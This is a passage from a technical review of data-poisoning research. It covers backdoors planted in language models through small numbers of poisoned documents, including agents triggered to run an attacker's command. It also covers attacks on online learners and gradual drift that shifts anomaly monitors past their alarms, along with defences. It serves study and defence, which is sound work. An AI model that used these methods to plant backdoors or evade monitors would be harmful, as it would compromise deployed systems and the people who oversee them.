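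The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more than the size of the data set. With 1,000 examples, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. This supports the earlier worry about agents that have few observations and so need large updates.

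Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as a policy for stealing data.

### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not do this with the models they had poisoned with 250 documents. In smaller tests, they found that extra training could weaken a backdoor considerably. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter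 model. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose examples so well.

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and a fuller training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest agent. Counting a single success in 32 tries favours the attacker, though a real attacker would often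 get many tries too. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never ran the command and were as capable overall as unpoisoned ones, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

This experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250 documents contain. The attack still had some success, meaning more than none, on the largest model when 0.0005% of the training tokens, or about 500,000, were poisoned.

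Poisoning that uses no trigger can fade with further training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the first company than to the same statement with the names swapped. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, this rate rose by 19 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the increase shrank to 2.6 points after instruction training on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

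Larger models kept more of the poisoning's effect in one study and less in the other. The difference may come from the trigger. Clean training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could remove a general preference, but it is unlikely to pair the trigger with a harmless response. Nobody has tested this explanation in these two set-ups, and their training data also differed in other ways.

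A poisoned model can also spread beyond its developer. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that language researchers tend to share pretrained models because training is expensive, and that clinical researchers build on these models. A hospital could inherit a backdoor this way even if all its own records were accurate.

### Is share or count the better measure?

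The attacker's share of the data matters when the size of each reading is limited. Suppose honest sensor readings average 10 and the sensor cannot report more than 1,010. One reading of 1,010 among 1,000 raises the mean only to 11, and the attacker needs ten of them to raise it to 20. Further honest readings pull the mean back towards 10, so the attacker has to keep adding false readings as honest ones arrive.

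Something similar seems to hold for a language model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of the training text and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase approximately followed a power law, C × (share)^a, in which C and a changed with model size and training time. In a smooth textbook case, such as estimating a mean, a would be 2, because doubling the share of false readings doubles the shift in the mean and so quadruples the added squared error. The language models' exponent was not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that contain much of the useful information. They did not test whether the number of poisoned tokens would predict the damage better than their share.

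The evidence suggests that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. Clean data don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean text.

Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for poison that has no trigger. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives the approximate token counts below. The shifts are from before instruction training.

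| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points |

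The shift rises steadily with the number of poisoned tokens. The poisoned share of the training data predicts the shift poorly. At a share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far as the smaller one. The three model sizes in between fit roughly the same pattern. Graf and colleagues did not make this comparison, and it cannot separate the effect of more poisoned tokens from the effect of model size, since a larger model may learn more from each token.

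An attacker has to make far more attempts than the number of poisoned documents needed in the corpus, because most attempts fail. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The combined chance is about 0.13%. At that rate, 250 successes would take roughly 190,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to 1 million. Automated software could post that many comments, but Graf and colleagues did not test this on live sites, where spam controls might block many of them.

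The figure of 250 in this estimate is also uncertain, because the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting may therefore be less effective against plausible falsehoods than against gibberish backdoors.

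The difference between the share and the number of poisoned examples matters most for very large data sets. Fifty poisoned examples are a trivial share of a web corpus but 5% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000. An agent that has to learn from a few hundred observations in the field would have even fewer clean examples.

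## Shifting a model that updates on a data stream

An online learner is a model that updates on each new item or batch of a data stream. An attacker can send it one false item, see how the model responds and choose the next item accordingly, whereas an attacker who poisons a fixed data set has to prepare all the poison in advance. But the attacker of an online learner has to act before knowing what honest data will arrive later.

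### A running average

Suppose a monitor estimates the normal level of a sensor by moving its estimate 5% of the way to each new reading. The true readings have all been 100, so the estimate is 100 when an attacker starts reporting 200. The first false reading raises the estimate to 105, and the second raises it to only 109.75 because the remaining gap is smaller. After n consecutive false readings, the estimate has moved 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the way from 100 to 200. It passes the halfway point on the fourteenth false reading, when it reaches about 151.

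The same 14 readings would hardly affect an ordinary average with a long history. If that average already included 1,000 honest readings, the 14 would raise it from 100 to 101.4. To follow drift, the running average gives old readings less and less weight, so a long honest history gives it little protection.

The attacker's readings lose weight too. Once honest readings resume, 14 of them undo just over half of the shift, so the attacker has to keep sending false ones. If a share q of the readings is false, the estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

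q × (200 − m) = (1 − q) × (m − 100), so m = 100 + 100q

The estimate settles at q times the attacker's value, with both measured from the honest level. If every fifth reading is false, the estimate moves between about 118 and 122. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the items on average, and prove upper limits on the damage to some simple learners.

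Suppose genuine readings average 100 and an attacker controls one reading in five. To bring the estimate to 150, the attacker has to report 350. If the monitor accepts nothing above 200, the long-run average of the estimate can't exceed 120, however well the attacker times the false readings. An attacker who watches the estimate faces the same limit but can see when to stop.

Timing matters more if the estimate only has to be wrong at a particular moment. A reading has a weight of 5% when it arrives, 2.4% after 14 more readings and 0.03% after 100. Suppose an attacker can send 14 false readings and plans a break-in for noon. The attacker does best to send them all just before noon, which puts the estimate at 151. Spreading them evenly over the last 280 readings before noon would leave it at about 105.

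### Which items to alter

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied the timing of attacks on a linear classifier that takes one gradient step on each example. The attacker can alter at most K examples in a stream of 400. The attacker is clairvoyant, meaning that it knows the whole stream and its order in advance, and it also knows the learning algorithm, its settings and any defences. This is a worst case, because no real attacker knows the future.

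Altering one example changes every later model. To find the best alteration, the attacker calculates the factor by which each later update multiplies the change, then multiplies these factors together. The factor is always 0.95 in the running average, while in the classifier it depends on the current model and the next example.

Wang and Chaudhuri considered two goals. In the semi-online case, the attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream and then releases the result. In the fully online case, the attacker wants to cause errors throughout the stream. One of their attacks alters a single unbroken run of examples and searches for the best place to put it:

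| Learner's step size | Best place if only the final model matters | Best place if the whole stream matters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start |
| Shrinks slowly (1/√t) | End | Start |
| Shrinks fast (1/t) | Start | Start |

The running average helps explain the first row. A late item has lost the least weight by the end of the stream, while an early item can affect many later models. When the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the 400th step is 1/400 the size of the first, so late items have little effect.

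In these experiments, the attacks were more effective against the learner whose step size shrank fastest, even though a shrinking step size should help a mature model resist new poison. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that this learner was more vulnerable because it depends so heavily on its first few examples. A defender could use this schedule more safely if the early data came from a trusted source, but the model would adapt poorly to later drift.

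The best attack on the whole stream was usually "teach-and-reinforce". The attacker alters an opening block of examples to teach the model the wrong rule, then alters examples at regular intervals to stop unaltered data from correcting it. In some cases, the search produced an attack that had no opening block and spread all the changes evenly.

Wang and Chaudhuri compared their attacks with one that ignored the order of the data and one that only flipped labels. Their attacks did better on handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and spam, but not on an artificial data set with two features. The attacker could often alter a large share of the data. In the analysis of which positions in the stream it chose to alter, the limit was 40 of the 400 examples for digits and footwear, 80 for spam and 160 for the artificial data.

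### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave the attacker no knowledge of future data. They described the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable winds. The state is the current model θₜ together with the honest item zₜ that has just arrived. The control is the item aₜ that the attacker substitutes for it. The learner's update rule f then produces the next model:

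θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

At each step the attacker pays

cost = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's target) + (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ)

The second term is the penalty for making the change, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to reaching the target. The attacker tries to minimise the total penalty over time, counting each step slightly less than the one before.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the false items:

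- The clairvoyant attacker knows every future item and plans the whole attack at once.
- The greedy attacker minimises the cost of the current step and ignores later ones.
- The planning attacker estimates what future data will look like from the items it has seen. It works out a sequence of false items for an imagined future, uses only the first and then plans again when the next real item arrives.
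- The reinforcement-learning attacker practises on simulated streams before the attack and learns a policy for choosing false items. It doesn't need the formula for the learner's update rule.

In a small test, the learner tracked the centres of two groups of numbers, one around −1 and the other around +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2. Honest data would pull them inwards, but the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. The costs over 500 steps were:

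| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planning attacker did less than 1% worse without knowing the future data than with it. The honest items all came from one fixed distribution, so past data were a good guide to future data. The gap would probably be larger on a stream that drifts, because the attacker's estimate would go out of date.

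The running average shows why the greedy attacker did so badly. Measure distances so that the honest level is 0 and the attacker's target is 1, and suppose the attacker shifts every reading by u. The estimate eventually settles at u. If the cost per step is the square of the remaining distance plus the square of the shift, the long-run cost is

(1 − u)² + u²

The cost is lowest at u = 0.5, where it is 0.5, compared with 1 for no attack. The greedy attacker counts only the immediate effect of each reading, which is 5% of its total effect over time, so it chooses shifts that are much too small. The estimate settles where u = 0.05 × (1 − u), which gives a u of about 0.048 and a cost of 0.91. This is 9% lower than with no attack, close to the 7% reduction that the greedy attacker achieved in the test.

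Zhang and colleagues also ran 300-step attacks on ten tasks with real data, five with a classifier and five with a clustering method. On all ten tasks, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on the seven tasks where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time cut its horizon to 20 steps, and the reinforcement-learning attacker did better than the planning attacker.

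The attackers that looked ahead made large changes early and needed only small ones later to hold the model near the target. On several of the classifier tasks, their total cost over roughly the first 50 steps was higher than with no attack. A defender who looks for unusual items may therefore be most likely to notice such an attack at the start. The false items may look less unusual by the time the model is visibly wrong.

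Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker's loss from not knowing the data distribution shrinks as it sees more data. For a distribution over a finite set of items, their upper bound on this loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items seen. But at the discount used in the experiments, the bound is too loose to be useful until the attacker's estimate is within about 0.01 of the true distribution, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. The experimental results are better evidence that attackers can succeed without knowing future data.

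### A critical threshold

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out the eventual effect of such an attack on simple linear learners. In their "teacher-student" set-up, one model, the teacher, supplies the correct labels and another, the student, learns from them. The attacker alters only the labels, before they reach the student.

The attacker has a target model that it wants the student to copy. It replaces each correct label y with a mixture of y and the target's label y′:

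altered label = (1 − a) × y + a × y′

When a is 0 the label is correct, and when a is 1 it is the one the target would give. Let m be how far the student has moved from the teacher (0) to the target (1). The attacker balances two costs:

C × a² + (1 − m)²

C is the price of altering labels, so a low C means a strong attack. As with the running average, a constant alteration eventually moves the student by the same amount, so m = a. The total cost is then lowest when

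m = 1/(C + 1)

In this steady state, the student is a quarter of the way to the target when C is 3, halfway when C is 1, and three-quarters of the way when C is 1/3.

The position changes smoothly with C, but the student's accuracy may not. Suppose the attacker wants to flip every label, so the target always gives the opposite of the correct answer. If the teacher's weights are w, the target's are −w, and the student's are

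(1 − m) × w + m × (−w) = (1 − 2m) × w

The sign of the student's output determines its answer. While m is below one half, 1 − 2m is positive and every answer is correct. The sign flips once m passes one half, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero as C drops below 1.

An operator who monitors only accuracy would miss the shift until accuracy collapsed. At m = 0.4, the student still answers everything correctly, but its outputs have shrunk to a fifth of their proper size. Checking the size of the outputs would reveal the shift earlier, at least in this simple case. In practice, the student's weights fluctuate from one update to the next, which would make the threshold less sharp.

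### Why small batches help the attacker

The result 1/(C + 1) applies to very large batches, which all look much alike. Small batches vary more, and an attacker who sees each batch before altering it can take advantage of this. Margiotta and colleagues found that a greedy attacker moves the student to

m = 1/((P/(P + 2)) × C + 1)

where P is the number of examples in a batch. The results at C = 1 are:

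| Batch size | Distance moved towards the target | Value of C below which label flipping succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | about 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 1 |

The advantage comes from altering some batches more than others. The teacher and the target disagree strongly about some inputs and hardly at all about others, and altering a label affects the student more when the disagreement is large. Let Q be the average squared disagreement in a batch, scaled so that its long-run average is 1. An alteration of size a pulls the student towards the target by an amount proportional to a × Q.

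An attacker who always uses the same a gets a shift of a and pays C × a². Another attacker could alter each batch in proportion to its Q, using a = k × Q. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, Q² averages 1 + 2/P, which has these consequences when each update is small:

shift = k × (1 + 2/P)

cost of altering labels = C × k² × (1 + 2/P)

This attacker needs only P/(P + 2) times as much effort to cause the same shift, where P is the batch size. That is a third of the effort with batches of one, five-sixths with batches of ten, and nearly all of it with very large batches.

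This greedy attacker does much better than the one Zhang and colleagues tested because Margiotta and colleagues included a calibrated weight on the next step's effect in its objective. The weight makes up for the later effects that a greedy attacker would otherwise ignore. The attack takes little computation because the attacker still doesn't have to plan ahead, but someone has to set the weight correctly first.

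Margiotta and colleagues then attacked learners with more complex designs, using MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. The experiments supported the theory's main conclusions, and greedy attacks were again very efficient, especially with small batches. This matters for an agent in the field that updates on each observation, because its batch size is one. Collecting larger batches would reduce the advantage that small batches give the attacker, but the agent would adapt more slowly.

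The theory assumes that the attacker can alter every label, which favours the attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker can alter only a random share q of the labels, and that each altered label must lie between the correct label and the target's. The linear student can then move at most a fraction q of the way to the target, so the attacker would need to control more than half the labels to flip the student's answers. An attacker who can send inputs but not choose their labels couldn't use this attack.

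### What the attacker has to know

The attackers in these studies know a great deal, even without knowing future data. Zhang and colleagues' planning attacker needs the learner's update rule, its starting model and all the data so far, from which it can calculate the current model exactly. It can also replace any item, although larger changes carry a larger penalty. The reinforcement-learning attacker doesn't need the formula for the update rule, but it still sees the current model when choosing each false item.

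Some later work extends the attack to other kinds of learner but keeps these assumptions. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) goes beyond simple models whose loss has a single lowest region, but its attacker knows the model's weights and how the learner combines and applies its updates. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), the attacker has a limited budget for each attack but can see the current model and data.

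Other work assumes the attacker knows much less. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) describes an attacker who can only send queries to a model that adapts during use. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or parameters and can't control when their samples arrive among those of other users. They can prepare poisoned samples in advance, but then can't adjust them as the model changes.

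Su and colleagues tested how much that chance is worth. They compared poison made with their substitute model, which learns from the target's answers, with poison made using only the original model and poison made using the true current parameters. The table shows the resulting error on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C:

| Adapting method and type of poison | No attack | Original model only | Substitute that tracks the model | True current parameters |
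|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, uncertain inputs | 19.72% | 37.27% | 73.86% | 73.62% |
| TENT, confidently wrong inputs | 19.72% | 38.09% | 54.07% | 56.75% |
| EATA, confidently wrong inputs | 18.03% | 23.28% | 45.20% | 52.32% |

The attack was much stronger when the attacker tracked the model as it changed, which didn't require direct access to the parameters. The attacker used a substitute that learned from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible label. Hiding a model's weights is therefore a weak defence if an attacker knows the original model and can see these probabilities. An attacker who saw only the chosen label would have less information.

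The advantage of tracking the model also depends on how the attacker makes the poisoned images. All the attacks in the table keep the poisoned images' internal signals close to those of ordinary images. Without this restriction, uncertain inputs made using only the original model raised TENT's error to 63.00%, while those made using the substitute raised it to 72.77%. Tracking the model still helped, but much less than with the restriction.

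*Learning to Attack* (2026) studies an attacker who targets a contextual bandit, a system that repeatedly chooses among several options using information about each and then receives a reward for its choice. For example, a news site might use one to choose which article to show. The attacker sees the true information and the bandit's choice, but not the reward or the bandit's parameters. It can change the information only slightly each time and has a fixed total budget, so it has to learn when a change is worth making.

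An attacker who can alter only a few items must also decide, as each item arrives, whether to alter it. *Online Adversarial Attacks* studies this problem for evasion and compares it to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each before meeting the next. Such an attacker will sometimes use up its few changes too early or wait too long. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker avoids both mistakes because it sees the whole stream before altering anything.

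Tests with simpler attacks may therefore make a learner look safer than it is. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports tests of several streaming learners on network data, using flipped labels and added noise as attacks. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is best. After defensive training, the best learner scored 0.904 against flipped labels at the highest poisoning rate, and the best score against noise was 0.933. But label flipping was one of the weaker attacks in Wang and Chaudhuri's comparison, so these scores don't show how well the learners would resist an attacker who follows the model and adjusts the attack.

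## Slow attacks that look like real change

An attacker can imitate drift, the ordinary change in data over time, to hide from a system that learns during operations. For example, when a company moves its meetings to video calls, every office computer starts sending more data. An intruder who sends slightly more data each week can leave the same record. If the intruder's traffic matches what a real change would have produced, nobody can tell the two apart from the traffic alone.

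In the earlier sensor example, a fixed limit on the readings also limited how far an attacker could move the estimate. The network monitor lacks this protection, because its alarm line moves with its estimate.

### A centre and an alarm radius

The monitor can be described as a centre with an alarm radius, r. It accepts and learns from points within r of the centre and raises an alarm for any other point. Suppose the centre is 100 megabytes an hour and r is 50. An intruder who wants to send 300 megabytes an hour without an alarm has to move the centre to 250, a shift of 3r.

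The most effective false point lies on the boundary, in the direction the intruder wants to move the centre. If each new point has a weight of 1/1,000 in the average, a boundary point moves the centre by r/1,000, where r is the distance from the centre to the boundary. The intruder needs 3,000 such points to move the centre by 3r, which takes about four months at one point an hour.

Suppose instead that the monitor never forgets and averages over everything since its first 1,000 points. The first false point still moves the centre by about r/1,000, but the thousandth moves it by only r/2,000. After i false points, the total shift is

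r × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/1,000)

A shift of 3r now takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1) points. That is about 19,000, or more than two years of hourly points.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved both results for detectors that combine many features. If a detector always weights its existing data as n points, i false points shift its centre by i/n radii. If it starts with n points and never discards any, they shift it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Kloft and Laskov credit this second result to Nelson and Joseph (2006). In both cases the attacker sends every point and knows the detector's current state. Pushing the centre as far as possible at each step is also the best long-term plan, so this attacker gains nothing from planning ahead, as in the control formulation.

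The table applies these formulas to three monitors. The last row shows a genuine change small enough that the monitor accepts the new points.

| | Forgets (each point counts for 1/1,000) | Never forgets, 1,000 points so far | Never forgets, 100,000 points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| False points for a shift of 0.18r | 180 | 197 | 19,700 |
| False points for a shift of r | 1,000 | 1,718 | 172,000 |
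| False points for a shift of 3r | 3,000 | 19,100 | 1.9 million |
| Honest points to adjust halfway to a new normal level | 693 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A monitor with a long memory is much harder to mislead, but it takes far longer to adjust to a real change. After 100,000 hourly points, such a monitor would need more than 11 years to adjust halfway. Its memory gives little protection against small shifts while the monitor is new.

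Points that always lie on the boundary form a suspicious pattern, so an intruder might place each one only halfway to it. This doubles the number of points needed for a shift of 3r to 6,000 if the monitor forgets. The increase is much larger, from 19,100 to about 402,000, if the monitor started with 1,000 points and never forgets.

The i/n result assumes that each new point replaces an average or random point. Many detectors drop the oldest point instead, which helps the attacker at first because genuine points leave the window while false ones stay. Under this rule, the first 1,000 false points move a 1,000-point window by about 1.7r.

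Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point nearest to the new one, which might be expected to keep the window varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved steadily, and it moved faster when there were more features. With many features, this rule was less secure than replacing an average point.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

Other people's traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose an attacker supplies a share ν of the points and honest points average the original level. Each false point moves the centre forward by r/1,000, while each honest point pulls it back by a thousandth of the distance it has moved. If that distance is D radii, the two effects balance when

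ν = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can move the centre by about 0.05r in the long run, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25r. The centre moves no further, however long the attack continues. This limit protects much better than a long memory, which only slows the attacker down.

But the calculation assumes that the monitor keeps learning from honest points however far the centre has moved. Once the centre is more than r from the honest level, ordinary traffic starts to raise alarms and the monitor stops learning from it, so nothing pulls the centre back. If every honest point sits exactly at the original level, an attacker with slightly more than half the points can reach this stage and then move the centre as far as they like. Honest points usually vary, so some fall outside the radius earlier, and the attacker may need a smaller share.

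Kloft and Laskov dealt with this by limiting false alarms. If the share of harmless traffic that raises an alarm exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier model and pauses learning. The average long-run shift, in radii, is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If the attacker controls 14% of the points and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, this is 0.169, compared with 0.163 from the simpler formula.

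They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. They made the attacks resemble ordinary requests in everything except the malicious content, so the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. When the attacker supplied all the new data, every attack on a detector trained on 250 requests succeeded after the attacker had replaced at most 35% of that number.

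When honest traffic is mixed in, the formula implies that the attacker needs at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. The predicted minimum of 15.2% was for one attack on a Microsoft web server. In a simulation, poisoning failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

Kloft and Laskov argued that such a share would be very hard to obtain on a busy website. It would be much easier to obtain on a quiet internal server, where a single hijacked machine might supply most of the traffic.

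The limit on false alarms works only if the operator knows which alarms are false, which the experiments determined using a set of known harmless requests. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. But a real change in traffic also causes false alarms. The safeguard would then pause learning just when the monitor needs to adjust, and someone would have to decide whether the change was genuine. The theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that honest traffic stays centred on its original level.

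### A spam filter and a traffic detector

Earlier experiments showed how retraining on live data can go wrong. Nelson (2010) describes two of them in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

One attack, first published in 2008, targeted SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary or a long list of words common in online discussions. The filter's owner correctly labels these emails as spam, and the filter learns to associate thousands of ordinary words with spam. It starts to send legitimate mail to the spam folder or mark it as uncertain. With 10,000 ordinary emails in the training set, half of them spam, adding 101 attack emails (1% of the total) made the filter unusable.

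Nelson's defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests how each email affects the filter's accuracy before the filter learns from it. In outline, the defender trains the filter with and without the email, compares the two versions on mail with known labels, and rejects the email if accuracy falls too much. The test is well suited to catching dictionary emails because each one changes the scores of so many words at once.

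A gradual attack is much harder for such a test to detect. In the centre-and-radius example, each false point moves the boundary by a thousandth of r, which would change almost no decisions. Three thousand points could pass the test one by one and together move the centre by 3r. A test based on old mail could also reject honest email about a new subject, because learning from it might lower accuracy on the old mail.

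The other study, from 2009, concerned a detector for unusual traffic on Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes and 144 routes, including those that start and end at the same node. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that accounted for most of the variation in traffic. It subtracted these patterns from the current traffic and raised an alarm if too much was left over. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first add irregular extra traffic to it, known as chaff. This increases the variation on that route, so PCA may come to treat surges there as normal.

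In the gradual version, which Nelson calls the "Boiling Frog" attack, the detector retrains every week and the attacker adds slightly more chaff each time. He tested four rates of increase:

| Weekly increase in chaff | Time for chaff to double | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 weeks | Many weeks to raise the rate of missed attacks substantially |
| 2% | 35 weeks | Many weeks to raise the rate of missed attacks substantially |
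| 5% | 14 weeks | Substantially more missed attacks within a few weeks |
| 15% | 5 weeks | Substantially more missed attacks within a few weeks |

The slower attacks were harder to notice. An attacker with no deadline can therefore choose a rate that resembles the network's own growth.

ANTIDOTE, the replacement detector, looks for the main patterns using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme values, much as a median is less sensitive to them than a mean. It also sets its alarm threshold differently, because the usual formula would have flagged too much normal traffic. The two detectors performed about equally well on clean data, but with 10% chaff, the original became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE was only slightly affected.

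That comparison used an attack within a single training period, so it is weaker evidence about poisoning that builds up over months. A robust measure can discount a few unusual values, but after a year of gradual increases, the attacker's traffic may no longer be unusual.

### When no defence can guarantee recovery

More recent work studies the same problem in continual learning, where a model trains on a sequence of tasks or data sets while trying to keep what it learned before. Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when a learner can still reach the right answer if an attacker poisons some of the tasks. They studied regularisation-based methods, which penalise the model for moving away from its previous parameters. With a single parameter w, each update is

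new w = the value that minimises: loss on the current task + ½ × H × (w − old w)²

The larger H is, the closer the model stays to its old value and the less it follows the new data. With one parameter and a constant H, this behaves like the running average in the previous section.

They classified attacks along three dimensions:

- **Frequency:** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number.
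- **Magnitude:** An attack is unbounded if the attacker's budget per task grows at least as fast as the number of tasks, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Pattern:** An attack is shifted if the changes push in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average zero.

Hu and Duan's results depend on the combination:

| Frequency | Magnitude | Pattern | Can the learner reliably reach the right answer? |
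|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check between tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and a robust choice of H speeds it up |

The case in the first row includes the slow attack on the network monitor. The proof uses a learner that estimates one number from a series of noisy readings. The attacker adds the same amount, Δ, to every reading. Let c be the weight the learner keeps on its old estimate at each step. After T steps, its average error is

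Δ + (product of all the c's) × (starting error − Δ)

If the learner ignores new data so much that the product doesn't shrink to zero, part of its starting error would remain even without an attack. If it follows new data enough for the product to shrink to zero, its error approaches Δ.

The effect of an attack that only adds noise depends on how much it adds. Averaging T equally noisy readings divides the variance of the noise by T, and no other set of weights that sums to one reduces it further. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to T, the two effects cancel and the error never disappears.

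The theorem establishes only that some cases defeat every regularisation-based method. In the case Hu and Duan constructed, the attacker poisons every task, so the learner receives exactly the data it would receive if the true value were higher by Δ. An attack on one task in ten also counts as frequent by their definition, but the proof doesn't show that such an attack is unbeatable. A defender could compare the poisoned task with the other nine.

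### Comparing one task with the next

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan proposed a check on the size of the model's updates. A large update may come from a poisoned task, or from an honest task that is correcting a model corrupted by an earlier attack. Their check therefore combines the last two updates to cancel the effect of everything before them.

The running average shows how this works. Suppose the estimate moves 5% of the way towards each reading. If u₁ and u₂ are the last two updates, then

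u₂ − 0.95 × u₁ = 0.05 × (latest reading − reading before it)

The old estimate cancels out, so the result depends only on the difference between the two readings. Suppose the estimate is 100 when a false reading of 200 arrives, followed by an honest reading of 100. The updates are +5 and −0.25, and the formula gives −5, which reflects the gap of 100 between the readings. The check does not show which reading was false, so the learner discards both and returns to its earlier estimate.

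Comparing neighbouring readings works well against a sudden change, but a slow attack can avoid detection. An attacker who raises the readings from 100 to 200 in steps of 1 never creates a difference of more than 1 between neighbours. If ordinary readings vary by more than that, the check finds nothing.

Hu and Duan proved that, with this check, the final error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total. With ten poisoned tasks, increasing the total from 100 to 1,000 cuts the bound to a tenth. If the attacker instead poisons a tenth of all tasks, K²/T grows with T and the bound becomes useless.

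The proof covers linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels, and it assumes that one fixed rule generates all the honest labels. The learner can therefore treat a lasting change in that rule as an error, whereas a system that learns during operations may need to adapt to the change.

The defence against frequent, bounded noise assumes that every task may be poisoned, and it discards none of them. It works out the directions in which the attacker's noise would do the most damage and adjusts H to make the model less sensitive in those directions. This can help only if the noise averages zero, because a consistent push would still accumulate.

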